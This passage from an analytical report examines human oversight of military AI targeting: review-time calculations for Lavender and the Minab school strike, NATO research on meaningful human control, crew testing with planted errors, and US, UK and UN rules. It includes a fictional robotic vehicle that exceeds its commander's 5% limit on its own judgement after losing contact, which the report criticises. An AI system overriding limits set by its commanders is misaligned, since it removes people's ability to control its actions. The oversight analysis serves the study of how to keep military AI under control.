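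It is unclear whether the teams would have questioned the target, but they would have looked for different information. A targeting analyst may look for confirmation that a site is military, while a civilian-harm specialist looks for signs of ordinary life, such as a playground. But one specialist could not have examined 1,000 sites before the first day, and even with the old team of ten, Centcom would have had to choose which sites to examine. It might have been unlikely to choose the school if the database gave no sign of civilians there.

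In September 2026, a United Nations fact-finding mission issued the most authoritative independent finding so far, which concerns verification rather than software. It concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reported. This standard is lower than proof in a criminal court, and the mission's report is not binding.

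The Pentagon has not published its own account of the school strike in Iran. According to earlier news reports, a preliminary review had found by early March that the United States was probably responsible. In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its probe (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The same month, CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review of the strike (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*).

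By the autumn, the main investigation had been nearly complete for months. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a plan to withhold the report until after the midterm elections. Hegseth's advisers had told staff that it would not be released until after 3 November at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which relayed Bloomberg's reporting. A week after the elections, the House of Representatives voted 211 to 204 to send an impeachment resolution against Hegseth to a committee, effectively killing it (CBS News, *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution*). The resolution's charges included ignoring laws meant to limit civilian casualties. In late November, 72news.ru wrote that the causes of the strike still had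 not been named.

### How much time there was for each target

The average time available to review a target is simple to calculate. If *R* reviewers each work *H* hours on *N* targets, then:

time per target = *R* × *H* / *N*

B. testified that he spent 20 seconds checking each person Lavender recommended, and the calculation can show whether a shortage of staff explains such short checks. If "dozens" means 50 people a day, his checks took less than 17 minutes a day. Over an eight-hour shift, he could have spent almost ten minutes on each of them. Checking all 37,000 people for 20 seconds each would take about 206 working hours. Checking them for half an hour each would take 18,500 hours, which 100 officers could complete in about 23 eight-hour days.

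The army seems to have decided that checking a junior militant for longer than 20 seconds was not worth the effort, as one of the officers who defended the system argued. A shortage of staff does not fully explain the short checks. B. presumably had other work, and each officer also had to find time for senior targets, but an extra hour in B.'s day would have made little difference if officers still had to check only whether the target was a man.

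The Pentagon has not published the number of reviewers for Iran, so the table applies the formula to different numbers of reviewers. It assumes that each person works 12 hours and that together they review 1,000 targets. The first and last rows use the staffing levels from CSET's comparison, and the staffing level in the middle row is invented.

| Reviewers | Total review time per target | Time for each step, if five specialists review every target in turn |
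|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 100 | 72 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 2,000 | 24 hours | 4.8 hours |

These figures are illustrative, and the real ones could be higher or lower. Planners prepared the first day's targets before the war began, so they may have had several days to work on the list. If 20 people had spent five such days on it, each target would have received 72 minutes of staff time. But the staff using Maven also had to choose weapons, coordinate aircraft and respond to new information, which would have left less time to check evidence.

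The person who gives final approval has the least time to examine each target. A commander who individually approved 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each, even without eating or sleeping. The commander would have to delegate most of the approvals or approve targets in groups. Either can be reasonable if someone has already examined each target, but then the commander is mainly expressing confidence in the process by signing.

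An average review time also doesn't show how reviewers divide their time among targets. They could spend two minutes on a missile launcher in the desert, which may be enough, and an hour on a building in a town, but to do this they have to recognise which cases are doubtful. A record that described the Minab school as a military facility might have looked like an easy case.

More time would have helped at Minab only if somebody had used it to look at different evidence. Rereading the database entry for an hour would have revealed nothing wrong, while a reviewer who opened a recent satellite image might have noticed the football pitch within a minute or two. The time per target therefore limits how much checking is possible but does not show how much took place.

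### What an approval record can show

Hegseth told the Senate that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal decisions. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that a human operator is always in the loop and that the operator and the chain of command are responsible. Nothing published about Minab contradicts the claim that people approved the strike, and the site went through the same multi-stage assessment as every other target.

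An ordinary approval record shows who approved a target and when, which helps assign responsibility. But B.'s 20-second check could have produced the same record as another officer's hour with the raw intelligence. If the system records only a click, an investigator cannot tell whether the officer looked at a new image, read a summary or assumed a colleague had done both.

Several approvals may be no better evidence than one if the reviewers rely on the same information. Suppose five reviewers each have a 50% chance of noticing that a site is a school. If they work independently and use different evidence, the chance that at least one notices is about 97%. If all five rely on the same incorrect database entry, the chance may be close to zero, even though the record would still contain five names.

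A longer chain of reviewers can weaken each check. An imagery specialist may assume that the analyst who entered the site confirmed its use, and a lawyer may assume that the specialist compared recent images. Some Centcom personnel apparently made a similar assumption about Maven. The commander at the end sees that everyone has approved, without knowing that each reviewer was relying on someone else.

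Witnesses told Congress at a hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This was expert testimony about a risk and did not establish what happened at Minab. Summers goes further, arguing that Western armed forces cannot keep their present standard of oversight while using AI targeting at machine speed. He wants them to redesign oversight rather than abandon it, and to agree in advance which judgements must stay with people.

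One such judgement is whether a lawful strike is wise. Summers explains that in British practice a legal adviser considers whether the military could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. A lawful strike might still divide an alliance or turn the local population against the force that carried it out. A ranked list of targets can obscure the question of whether to strike, because a target near the top looks like a task to complete.

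A more informative record would list the evidence that each reviewer opened, its date, and any facts that counted against the target. At Minab, it would have shown whether anyone had opened an image from after 2017, but not whether they had studied it. Investigators could combine such records with interviews, like those the Pentagon's investigators reportedly held with service members involved in the strike.

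Rejection rates would also help. Suppose that 10% of a system's recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch half of those. They would then reject at least 5% of all recommendations and have only about a 0.6% chance of approving 100 in a row. A unit that never rejects a recommendation is therefore either receiving much better ones than this or checking them much less well. None of the Israeli or American statements about human decisions gives a rejection rate.

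## NATO's research on building human control into a system

Much of what a reviewer needs to catch an error is decided before a system enters service, including how soon the warning comes and what the screen shows. HFM-330, a research group in NATO's Science and Technology Organization, spent four years studying how to build human control into a system from the start. Its members came from at least seven countries, including the United States, Germany and Australia.

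*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of Dstl, describes the approach. Boardman belonged to the group, whose final report, NATO STO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, came out in December 2025. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, the report lists 17 possible methods, from design guidelines to training, which the group hopes will form a basis for further research. The methods are therefore not yet a proven procedure.

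The report also presents a "bow-tie" model, which several members of the group had described in a book chapter, *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024). The model links the person and the machine to the organisation and society around them (GovConExec, *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*). On this view, a hurried training course can weaken human control even if the operators make no mistakes.

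### Why approval can come too late

The group built on the conditions for meaningful human control that Boardman and Butcher had proposed, such as freedom of choice and enough time. Its list has six conditions, because it separates understanding the situation from understanding the system. An officer may know what is flying towards a base but not know that one of the system's cameras has failed. Each condition can be met to different degrees, and several depend on choices made years before anyone uses the system.

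Time is the easiest to calculate. For example, a decision aid might warn an airbase about small drones and recommend whether to jam them. Its radar detects a drone 1,500 metres away, and the crew must stop it before it comes within 300 metres. At 20 metres per second, the drone covers those 1,200 metres in 60 seconds. If the software needs 10 seconds to classify the drone and the jammer takes 15 seconds to work, the crew have 35 seconds to decide.

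Now suppose the buyer saves money with a radar that detects drones at 1,000 metres. The drone covers the remaining 700 metres in 35 seconds, and the crew have only 10 of those seconds to decide. Reducing the detection range by a third reduces their decision time by more than two-thirds, and a better approval screen would not restore it.

Sometimes nobody can supervise a system while it acts. Boardman and McNeish mention jammed communications, threats that move too fast, and more systems or information than people can handle. In such cases, people may have to exercise control beforehand by limiting where, when and how the system can act. Someone who can press an approval button but has no real opportunity to intervene has only "nominal" control. They may become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for something they could not influence.

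### One decision aid from requirements to review

The buyer first has to state what the drone aid must let its users do. One of HFM-330's sample requirements is that a system must give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation, decide and act. Each project has to replace the bracketed words with a measurable value. For the drone aid, the value might be 30 seconds in at least 95% of alerts, which would rule out the cheaper radar.

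Leaving the number open is reasonable, because a drone alert and a satellite manoeuvre allow very different amounts of time. But each project then has to decide how much time is enough, which is the hardest question. A buyer could specify five seconds and still formally meet the requirement.

The designers then divide the work between people and software. They might let the software track and classify drones but let the crew decide whether to jam them. The crew need to see the camera image and any sensor faults alongside the label, and to be able to choose an action the software has not suggested. The designers could also block any recommendation to jam near a hospital's helicopter route. They cannot assume that extra information on the screen will make people better at finding errors, given the earlier experiments on explanations and confidence scores.

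Testing has to cover the crew as well as the classifier, in all the conditions where the base expects to use the aid. It also has to cover the other systems connected to the aid. If a neighbouring base's aid uses the same radar feed, alerts from the two aids may look like independent confirmation of one drone. Boardman and McNeish warn that people can control each system separately and still lose control of the combination.

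In training, the crew learn the aid's failures, such as mistaking gulls for drones at dusk. During planning, the commander adapts the aid to an operation by setting permitted sectors and hours, loading the schedule of friendly drone flights, and deciding what happens if nobody answers an alert. The Patriot crew could not have loaded their missing identification codes in the minute before they fired on the Tornado.

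When an alert sounds, the crew can still reject the recommendation, tighten the limits or switch the aid off, but the earlier stages determine whether they have good reasons and enough time to do so. Afterwards, a review should examine both how people used the aid and how well the software worked. Boardman and McNeish want crews to have a way to report a loss of control, and they want further review whenever engineers retrain a model or a unit uses it somewhere new. The findings may lead to a redesign or more tests.

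The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) reaches similar conclusions. Its toolkit is based on contributions from 49 people with technical, military, legal and political backgrounds. It divides a system's life into nine stages and recommends setting limits early, training everyone involved and passing feedback between stages. It makes procurement a separate stage, which makes sense because a contract can fix the radar's range before any operator sees the aid.

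The agreement is useful, but experts in this field often work together, so their views are only partly independent. Neither Boardman and McNeish's paper nor the toolkit's main recommendations are based on a trial comparing crews using systems built this way with crews using ordinary ones. Both rely on expert argument, though accidents such as the Patriot shootings support it.

Spreading control over many stages can also let each participant blame another. The buyer may blame the designer, who may blame the commander for using the aid in the wrong place. Boardman and McNeish's examples include recording who is responsible for the AI's effects. To be useful, such a record would have to name the person who accepted the 1,000-metre radar as well as the crew member who pressed the button.

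### What has advanced since the National Academies' agenda

The National Academies' 2022 report on human-AI teaming set out a research agenda for the US military, covering shared situation awareness, trust, interaction between people and AI, training and measurement. The committee stressed that a team's performance is not the sum of its members' individual performances, so separate tests of an operator and a classifier cannot show how well they work together. It also found that nobody had quantified how much each characteristic of a team matters, so a project with money for either a better display or another week of training had no formula for choosing between them.

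Measurement has advanced the most since then. Two meta-analyses of human-AI experiments gave researchers a common way to compare a human-AI pair with whichever of the two does better alone, though mostly on civilian tasks. The published results of the Air Force's planning sprints still don't include that comparison.

Research on trust has also progressed, because experiments such as those with West Point cadets and Israeli personnel record whether people follow advice as well as what they say about it. But many studies still measure only attitudes. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which US cadets were more willing to deploy in a team where people directed machines than in one where machines directed people. That preference does not show which team would make fewer mistakes.

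Researchers have tested many ways of presenting AI advice, with mixed results. There is less evidence on training, and the Wharton experiment with feedback and payment was too short to show whether its benefit lasts. NATO C2COE's *Towards Improved Pathways for Human–Machine Teaming in Command and Control* (2026), based on a workshop, still lists training, trust and knowledge of the system among the requirements for real teaming.

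Research on shared situation awareness seems to have advanced least. According to Hepworth and colleagues, researchers measure it only on the human side, usually with questionnaires, and have not defined what it would mean for the machine to understand the situation. For the drone aid, evaluators could get a rough measure by pausing a simulation and comparing the crew's list of drones with the software's list and the true list. This would reveal disagreements about facts, but not about what the enemy intends.

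### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues argue that meaningful human control, which they define as supervision by someone who can step in directly, is the wrong aim for highly autonomous machines. An enemy can jam the link that this supervision depends on, and waiting for a person gives up much of the machine's speed. They instead want "meaningful human command", modelled on mission command, in which a commander sets the purpose, limits and acceptable risk and lets subordinates decide how to do the job.

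One fictional example is a robotic vehicle that takes a wounded soldier to hospital. It offers three routes, and the commander chooses a partly hidden one. She tells it to put concealment before speed, to report if its risk of detection rises above normal limits, and to notify her with a recommendation if a change of route adds more than 5% to the journey time.

The vehicle first slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2% to 3%. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle tries to notify the commander, but the message does not get through, and it takes the detour anyway. She learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

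Hepworth and colleagues treat this as a success for disciplined initiative, but the story also shows a weakness in the proposal. The commander never said what the vehicle should do if it could not reach her, so it inferred that saving the soldier mattered more than staying within her limit. If a machine can exceed a limit whenever it judges that the purpose requires it, the limit protects people only as far as the machine's judgement is sound. The detour ends well in this fictional story, but it could have led into an ambush.

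Instructions fixed in advance could close this gap. Kate Devitt, a member of HFM-330, introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023 in connection with "advance control directives", which set out what a system may do in a range of situations. They resemble the medical directives that patients write in case they later cannot speak for themselves. The commander could have written, "If you cannot reach me, you may add up to 10%. Beyond that, return to the unit." Testers could check whether the vehicle obeys such a rule.

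But nobody can list every situation, and two sensible rules may conflict. For example, a system cannot follow rules to stay hidden and to return to its unit if the only way back crosses open ground. A broad statement of purpose covers more of these cases, but it is much harder to test because testers must first agree on what the commander would have wanted.

Hepworth and colleagues support both versions with argument. They ran no simulation or human trial, and they describe the vehicle's abilities as fictional. They still use the story and their review of the field to revise Robert Bunker's earlier assessment of how far the principles of mission command apply to machines. Bunker had answered "yes and no" for shared understanding, commander's intent, orders and initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four to "yes", with qualifications for understanding and initiative. The story can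 illustrate what these terms would mean for a machine, but it is not evidence that a real machine would behave that way.

The disagreement with HFM-330 is also smaller than the change of name suggests. Boardman and McNeish already count preset limits as a form of control, and accept that these may be the only option when communications fail. Hepworth and colleagues' objection applies most strongly to people who insist on constant supervision. Both approaches depend on designers, testers and commanders working carefully before the mission starts.

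### Adjustable autonomy and learning together

The vehicle in the story has adjustable autonomy, meaning that the division of decisions between person and machine depends on the situation. It acts alone within the commander's limits, requests guidance when it predicts that it will exceed them, and increases its own autonomy when the link fails. The National Academies cite a similar principle from NASA researchers, who wanted operators to direct how tasks move between people and automation.

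The important design choice is which conditions give the system more or less freedom. Hepworth and colleagues' vehicle gains freedom when it loses contact, whereas a more cautious design would stop or turn back. Neither is always right, since a wounded soldier may die while the vehicle waits. For the drone aid, the base might allow automatic jamming only during a mass attack. The enemy could then try to trigger that mode with cheap decoys, so the rule for changing modes needs as much testing as the modes.

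A related idea is that people and AI should learn from each other. The crew would learn when the aid makes mistakes, and the aid would learn from the crew's corrections. The aid could then adapt to local birds or a new type of drone faster than a distant engineering team could update it. The fictional vehicle also reviews its mission afterwards to improve its systems but, like the rest of the story, this is not evidence of a benefit.

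The crew and the aid could learn the same mistake. Suppose the crew often dismiss real drones at dusk as gulls. An aid that treats their decisions as correct will gradually stop raising those alerts. The crew and the aid will then agree more often, and both may seem to be improving, while more drones get through. A trial of such a system would need an independent record of what was in the sky, and would have to last long enough for both the crew and the aid to change.

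### A sticking plaster for insecure AI

One criticism of relying on a human in the loop is that the person becomes a "sticking plaster" for insecure AI. Adding an approval step costs less than repairing a classifier that an enemy can deceive, and it lets the buyer claim that somebody is in control. But if an intruder has altered the radar feed, the crew may see false evidence that supports the AI's false recommendation. They would then have almost no chance of catching the error, however carefully they looked.

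Human review can still help, because a crew member with a separate camera or a telephone line to the control tower may notice an attack that the software cannot detect. But the engineers have to provide and protect that second source of information, and they still have to secure the software. A project's safety case should specify which errors the operator is expected to detect and what information the operator will use to find them, rather than state only that "the operator will detect errors".

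### Testing a crew with planted errors

One way to fill in the square brackets in HFM-330's requirements is to plant wrong recommendations and count how many the crew accept. In a simulator, instructors could make the drone aid label a friendly drone as hostile or an attacking drone as a bird. They would mix these errors with correct recommendations and record the crew's final decisions. Nobody would be in danger, and the instructors would always know the right answer.

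Suppose the base wants 95% confidence that a crew misses no more than 5% of planted errors. A crew that misses exactly 5% has a 95% chance of catching any one error, so its chance of catching all of *n* independent errors is 0.95 to the power *n*. This first falls below 5% at *n* = 59, so the base can have the confidence it wants if the crew catches all 59. If the base wants to allow one miss, it needs 93 trials.

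| Test | Chance of passing if the crew really miss 5% | Chance of passing if they really miss 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 59 errors, no misses allowed | 4.9% | 30% |
| 93 errors, one miss allowed | 5.0% | 44% |

A crew that misses only 2% would fail the shorter version of the test seven times in ten, so failure does not prove that a crew is bad. The base also has to choose the version beforehand. If it starts with 59 trials and extends the test to 93 after a single miss, a crew that really misses 5% has about a 7.5% chance of passing. The base can then no longer claim 95% confidence.

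The trials must also be independent. If instructors keep showing the same three recordings, the crew will soon recognise them, and catching 59 errors will be little evidence that it would catch a different kind. Testing one crew on 59 errors also provides evidence only about that crew. Giving one error to each of 59 randomly chosen crews provides evidence about the average crew, but a few crews could still be very poor.

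A crew that rejected every recommendation would pass easily, so the test also has to count the correct recommendations that the crew reject. By the formula for human review, if the aid is wrong 5% of the time and the crew catch 95% of its errors, they must reject fewer than 5% of its correct recommendations to improve on the aid alone. Instructors should also run the scenarios with the crew alone, to find out whether the crew and the aid together do better than either alone.

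The hardest choice is how often to plant an error. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong, 59 errors require 1,180 recommendations, or about 30 shifts at 40 per shift. Planting an error in every second recommendation would shorten the test to three shifts but make the crew unusually suspicious. If the real aid errs once in 1,000 recommendations, even one in 20 is unrealistic, and a test at the true rate would take nearly 1,500 shifts. The measured miss rate will therefore probably be lower than in routine service.

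### What an update does to the result

The test result applies to one version of the software in one setting. An update can replace familiar errors with new ones. Suppose the crew miss 2% of familiar errors, but after an update, one error in ten is of a new kind that they miss half the time. Their overall miss rate rises to 6.8%, above the 5% limit. This can happen even if the update makes the aid more accurate, because the crew's miss rate depends on the kinds of errors that remain.

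A new setting can also make an old test result weaker evidence, even if the software stays the same. A crew tested at an inland base, for example, may never have seen the aid confuse drones with gulls. New colleagues, a different radar or a connection to another base's system can also change which errors occur and how easily people notice them. How much weaker the evidence becomes depends on how much the new conditions differ from the old ones, which is a matter of judgement. Among software changes, moving a menu probably matters less than retraining the classifier.

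A short retest after an update provides only weak evidence. If the crew catch 20 out of 20 planted errors, the base can be 95% confident only that they miss no more than about 14% of such errors. If updates arrive every month and a full test takes 30 shifts, the next version may arrive just as the test ends. The base could install updates less often, or plant errors during regular training so that evidence builds up between updates.

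Waiting for the retest is also risky, because the aid may be unable to recognise a new enemy drone without the update. Boardman and McNeish acknowledge that reassessing human control quickly during an operation will be difficult. A commander may be right to install an urgent update before the retest, but should then stop quoting the old 5% figure. Until new results are available, the base could narrow the sectors in which the crew may act on the aid's advice alone, and require a second sensor elsewhere.

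## What the rules require of the human

The main American, British and international rules on military AI call for human "judgment", "involvement" or "control", and mostly leave armed forces to decide how much is enough. None of them limits how many of an AI system's mistakes a crew may fail to catch, though a commander can measure this by testing the crew with planted errors.

An inspector checking whether a person really oversees a system could look for a signed approval, training records, the time available for each decision, the information the person saw, or measured performance, such as the share of planted errors that crews caught. The approval is the easiest to produce and the least informative, because an officer can sign without checking anything.

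### Directive 3000.09 and the word "appropriate"

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Lyngaas points out that the directive does not define "appropriate".

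The directive permits autonomous weapons, which it defines much as the ICRC does. A commander who decides where, when and against what to switch one on may have exercised enough judgement over the use of force, even if nobody approves the individual targets.

The Pentagon describes the rule more strictly. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes an official as saying that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That cannot be right by the usual definition, because an autonomous weapon attacks without waiting for approval.

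The directive's other requirements are easier to check. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) lists procedures to ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within a geographical area and allow people to stop them. The directive also requires realistic testing, operator training and controls that trained operators can readily understand. An inspector could ask for the test report, try the off switch and look at the display. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that people who operate a weapon or authorise its use must do so with "appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war. But the directive does not give operators a minimum time to decide or limit how many of the weapon's errors they may miss.

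Many autonomous weapons also need approval from a panel of senior officials before development and again before deployment. Some are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or mass attacks, so some air-defence systems need no such review. In March 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet had to undergo the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The Pentagon may have developed no weapon that needed the review, or it may have placed every candidate in an exempt category. Outsiders could not tell which, and four years later the department still would not discuss the reviews.

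Congress has since made waivers easier to track. The AGORA database of AI laws includes *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, which covers notification when the Pentagon waives the directive's requirements. A lawmaker could count the waivers but would miss any weapon that officials had judged exempt, because exempt weapons need no waiver.

### Why most decision support falls outside the directive

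The directive governs weapon systems, including semi-autonomous weapons that help an operator find or prioritise targets. Software that does this inside a missile launcher is therefore part of a weapon system. The same software usually isn't part of one when it runs on a headquarters server and sends a ranked list to a targeting officer, even though the officer's decision could kill just as many people.

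*Defining Autonomy*, by two researchers at CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues for extending the directive to such software. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the human does and does not require the weapon to be a physical object. Software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and decides when to strike could meet the definition, but people still picture a drone or a missile when they apply it. The paper therefore proposes that the definition cover any "agent", whether it is inside a munition or is software that commands one.

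The proposal is less clear about whether it covers decision support. CSIS's definition still requires that the agent be able to select and engage targets without further human intervention, so it would exclude a program that proposes 1,000 targets and waits for a click on each. But CSIS also writes that the directive would cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which could include a program that only summarises intelligence. Most of the software reportedly used in Gaza and Iran does not meet the definition but could fall under this broader description. The proposal is meant to help the United States field autonomous systems faster, not to make officers check recommendations more carefully.

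Others want a smaller change. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people often confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons, which can lead to dangerous oversights when forces deploy them. Tighter definitions would help an inspector decide which requirements apply to a weapon, but would not help with software that isn't part of one.

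### What changed in Washington in 2026

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is mainly about adopting AI quickly. Hegseth ordered that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, and the order implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. This clause limits what a company can forbid but does not specify how an officer should check a model's recommendation. Lyngaas reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the targeting process they may use AI.

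In June, President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by late November, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version.

Gallego feared a rapid revision could shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement. CSIS welcomed the annual review because AI changes much faster than the directive, which the Pentagon had revised once in a decade. Both views are reasonable, since a yearly review could remove requirements as easily as add them.

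The memorandum applies to AI throughout national security, including decision support. It requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action "as needed", but it does not specify how soon they must be able to act. A targeting staff that discovered a mistaken strike the next morning and then corrected its database could claim to have monitored the outcome and taken corrective action.

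Officials also had 120 days to create an AI curriculum for national security staff and to submit standard methods for testing AI systems. An inspector could check whether staff had taken the course, which must cover the capabilities and limitations of AI. The testing methods could be more useful if they measured how well people and AI decide together, but the memorandum does not require that. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only pays lip service to constitutional rights and privacy.

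Military doctrine has moved further from having a human approve each action. In April, the Pentagon approved new targeting principles that envision "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That would move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop". The doctrine says future wars may require fully autonomous systems and acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas". It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

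A Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". This is compatible with the doctrine if the actions that AI initiates are not critical, so much depends on who decides which actions are critical. The doctrine is not secret, but the Pentagon has not released it, and the latest public version dates from 2018, so an outside inspector could not check the current wording.

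### Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement"

The British Ministry of Defence's June 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervision in real time, or limits that people set on the system beforehand, as NATO's researchers also accept. "Involvement" is looser than the American "judgment", because an officer who sets the boundaries of a weapon's patrol area is involved in every attack inside them but may not have made any judgment about a particular target.

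JSP 936, *Dependable AI in Defence*, a ministry directive from November 2024, adds procedures for AI across defence, including tools that rank intelligence reports and tools that guide missiles. Each defence organisation must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams must assess ethical risks and refer the more serious ones to more senior people.

An inspector could therefore find out who is responsible for a British decision-support system and read its risk assessment. That is more than Directive 3000.09 offers for most American software of this kind. But JSP 936 sets no general minimum for review time or maximum for missed errors, so two projects could comply while giving their users very different chances of catching a mistake.

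The directive will matter more as Britain automates targeting. The government's 2025 Strategic Defence Review promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027, to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons. A network that recommends a target and a weapon to an officer is decision support. If it later assigned some targets by itself, the 2022 policy on weapons would also apply, even if much of the software stayed the same.

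In *Autonomous military targeting*, written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) criticised Britain's autonomous targeting plans over human control and civilian casualties. He also accused the Ministry of Defence of failing to record civilian harm. If he is right about the records, this is a serious problem for oversight too, because the ministry cannot work out how often its officers and software were wrong if it does not know whom its strikes have harmed.

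### Training against automation bias

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, also covers decision support. Endorsing states agree that they should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand a system's capabilities and limitations, make judgements suited to the context, and "mitigate the risk of automation bias".

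This clause names one of the main ways in which human review fails. It also covers people who approve the use of a system, such as a commander who never uses the software. But an inspector could confirm only that a course exists and that people attended it. A one-hour lecture would count, and there is little evidence on which training works. In one study, West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than members of the public did, but the study could not show that their training was the reason.

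A stronger clause would require states to test people before and after the course by giving them some wrong recommendations, and to count the correct recommendations they reject. The declaration is not legally binding, and nobody inspects compliance with it.

### The United Nations text on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols, but it has no protocol on autonomous weapons. On 4 September 2026, after more than a decade of talks, its expert group adopted a report containing elements for a possible instrument, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026), a Romanian news article, reported that the group had agreed by consensus.

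Negotiating drafts from 2025 referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines "judgement", the American term, and "context-appropriate", the British one, with the "control" that many other states wanted. All of them could accept it more easily than any one government's formula, but it does not specify how much judgement or control a given context requires.

The convention's 128 member states met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November to decide what to do with the report. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The states agreed only that the expert group should spend two more years developing an instrument and should recommend its legal form, according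 to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

More than 100 states wanted a treaty, but the convention works by consensus, so they could not outvote the others in Geneva. Russia actively obstructed stricter limits, and the United States did not support binding rules, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, which relayed reporting by the Guardian. In October, 163 states had approved a United Nations General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations.

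Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding instrument remained possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Nothing has changed yet for commanders or operators. The existing laws of war still apply, including the duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

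Even a binding protocol might not cover decision-support systems. Prompt Media points out that the Israeli targeting programs Lavender and Gospel helped people identify targets and are not automatically autonomous weapons. A state could comply with a ban on weapons that attack without human intervention by adding an approval button. To prevent this, a protocol would have to specify what the person must know and be able to do before pressing the button.

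### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The first version of the Political Declaration, from February 2023, had included a broader commitment that covered all actions critical to informing and carrying out a nuclear decision. The version that states endorsed in November 2023 left it out.

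The word "informing" matters because a president who decides alone formally controls the decision even if AI warned of an attack, estimated its size and ranked the possible responses. The Lima statement does not mention software of that kind. If such software raised a false alarm, the president might have only a few minutes to find the error, and perhaps no independent evidence.

Neither government appears to have renounced the statement, but it was never a treaty, and Biden left office two months later. Guidance accompanying his October 2024 memorandum on AI in national security had also forbidden agencies to take the human out of the loop for actions critical to informing or executing a president's nuclear decisions. NSPM-11 has since rescinded both the memorandum and the guidance.

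The defence act for fiscal year 2025 still makes it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. NSPM-11 also provides for a classified annex, which could contain a similar ban. But the public position on the software that informs a president is weaker than it was in 2024. Neither country has given the other a way to verify its compliance with the Lima statement, and inspecting the computers behind another state's nuclear command would reveal some of that state's best-kept secrets.

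### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A company that supplies an AI model can also restrict its use by contract. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the appeal court's opinion. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses", and it refused.

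On 3 March, Hegseth determined that Claude was a "supply chain risk", and the Pentagon soon ordered its removal from military systems within 180 days. The label normally applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. It let the Pentagon bar Claude from its contractors' work as well as its own.

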